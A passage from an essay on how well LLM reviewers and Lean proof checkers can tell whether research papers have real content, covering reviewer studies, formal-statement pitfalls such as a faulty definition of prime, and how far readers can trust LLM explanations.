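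All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This may matter for detecting empty papers, whose main fault is that something is missing, such as a claim or a usable definition. But one missing disclosure is much harder to notice than a missing thesis, so AI reviewers might catch an empty paper more easily.

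Combining models looks less effective when their reviews are compared with what human reviewers noticed. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' study of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Eight models together missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. As a panel, they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

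LLMs repeat one another more than people do. In Kim and colleagues' data, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in only 3 per cent. Favourable answers from three models are therefore weaker evidence that a paper makes sense than favourable answers from three independent experts. Asking three models is still usually better than asking one model three times in the same conversation, as Brooks's experience shows.

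*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that rewording a paper without changing its content can change the scores AI reviewers give it. It also describes audits of automated research systems, some of whose papers had hidden methodological failures. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With records of how the systems had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent. Even a better model can't recover facts that the text leaves out, so an outsider may gain more by giving a model the paper's data and code than by switching to a better one.

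Some journals already use AI reviewers for a narrower task. Since July 2026, TMLR has been trying out one AI review for each submission alongside the usual human reviews. The AI review covers only whether the work is sound.

None of these studies shows how often AI reviewers credit an empty paper with content. King and Worthington used researchers' drafts, Hamroun used published articles, and Litvak damaged papers, but they still made claims. An LLM that is good at finding mistakes in meaningful papers may also be good at recognising empty ones, but we can't assume its success rate is the same for both tasks.

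### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof written in its formal language follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. If Lean accepts the proof, as it did OpenAI's from October 2026, the formal statement is true, even if nobody can follow the argument. A dishonest author could hide an unproved assumption in a proof, but Lean can list every assumption the proof uses.

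A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the prose. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is very hard to prove. Suppose that someone announces a proof in Lean based on this invented definition:

n is prime if 1 divides n and n divides n

The definition should say that n is greater than 1 and that *only* 1 and n divide it. Without "only", every positive whole number counts as prime, because 1 divides every number and every number divides itself. The theorem now has a one-line proof:

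n = 1 + (n − 1)

This definition counts every positive number as "prime", so any even number n above 2 is the sum of two "primes", 1 and n − 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the formal statement is true. But the statement means only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive numbers, which is trivial.

An outsider could catch this mistake by trying the definition on 4, which it wrongly counts as prime. Other mistakes are harder to notice. A theorem can assume something impossible, for example that a number is both above 5 and below 4. Any conclusion then follows, because no such number exists. A formula copied from a paper may also mean something different in Lean, where subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0.

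Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but a person still has to do it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted that week in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

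The research organisation Epoch AI has a collection of 68 problems for testing AI systems in Lean. It took 50 of the formal statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. Epoch AI's staff reviewed these, but warn that they aren't Lean experts and that there may be errors.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 mathematics papers. It reported a major error in about 6 per cent of the papers. In another 28 per cent, the authors' intention was clear but their literal wording had a gap. Anyone putting such a theorem into Lean has to choose between the literal wording, which may be false, and the claim the authors probably meant.

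Lean rejects theorems with undefined terms, so a claim that someone has translated faithfully into Lean must have content. The redundancy behind GaugeZKP's method would pass this test, because it comes down to a short matrix calculation. The claim that the method reduces the computing resources needed for proofs in practice would be much harder to formalise, since it depends on particular computers and models. Most good papers outside mathematics would also be hard to put into Lean, so the lack of a Lean version isn't a bad sign.

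### Asking for an explanation instead of a verdict

When a paper can't be formalized in Lean, an outsider can ask an LLM to explain it, and a good explanation may supply the background they lack. The people who heard the laundry passage needed only its topic, and an LLM could have suggested one immediately. Someone who wants to check GaugeZKP's claim about redundancy needs to know how to multiply matrices, which an LLM can teach with as many examples as they like.

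A reader who relies on an LLM's explanation of a paper has to judge the explanation as well as the paper. The explanation's meaning may come from the LLM rather than the paper, as when models invented meanings for nonsense phrases in Olsen and Padó's study. It can also make readers more confident without improving their judgment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an LLM gives a plausible explanation of 95 per cent of papers with content and 80 per cent of empty ones. A plausible explanation is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a paper with content as for an empty one. If the reader started at 50 per cent, it raises the probability of content to about 54 per cent. The reader could also ask the LLM which sentence in the paper supports each part of the explanation, and look up every one. If 85 per cent of papers with content pass this test and only 20 per cent of empty ones do, a pass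 is 4.25 times as likely for a paper with content, and it raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent.

The most useful explanations give readers something they can check without trusting the model, such as a quotation, a worked case or a counterexample. A counterexample also shows that the claim it refutes has content.

How much a reader can check depends on what they already know. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to look for mistakes in a few dozen published papers from areas that interested him. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he checked and confirmed each one himself. One of the five was his own 2023 paper, in which he had long suspected that a calculation might be wrong.

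An outsider with the same five reports could probably have confirmed very few of them, however clearly the LLM explained them. They might get further by asking for smaller steps, each with an example, until they reached something they could work out themselves. But checking a proof that the whole GaugeZKP system is secure would probably take months of study, and until then the outsider would have to rely on the LLM.
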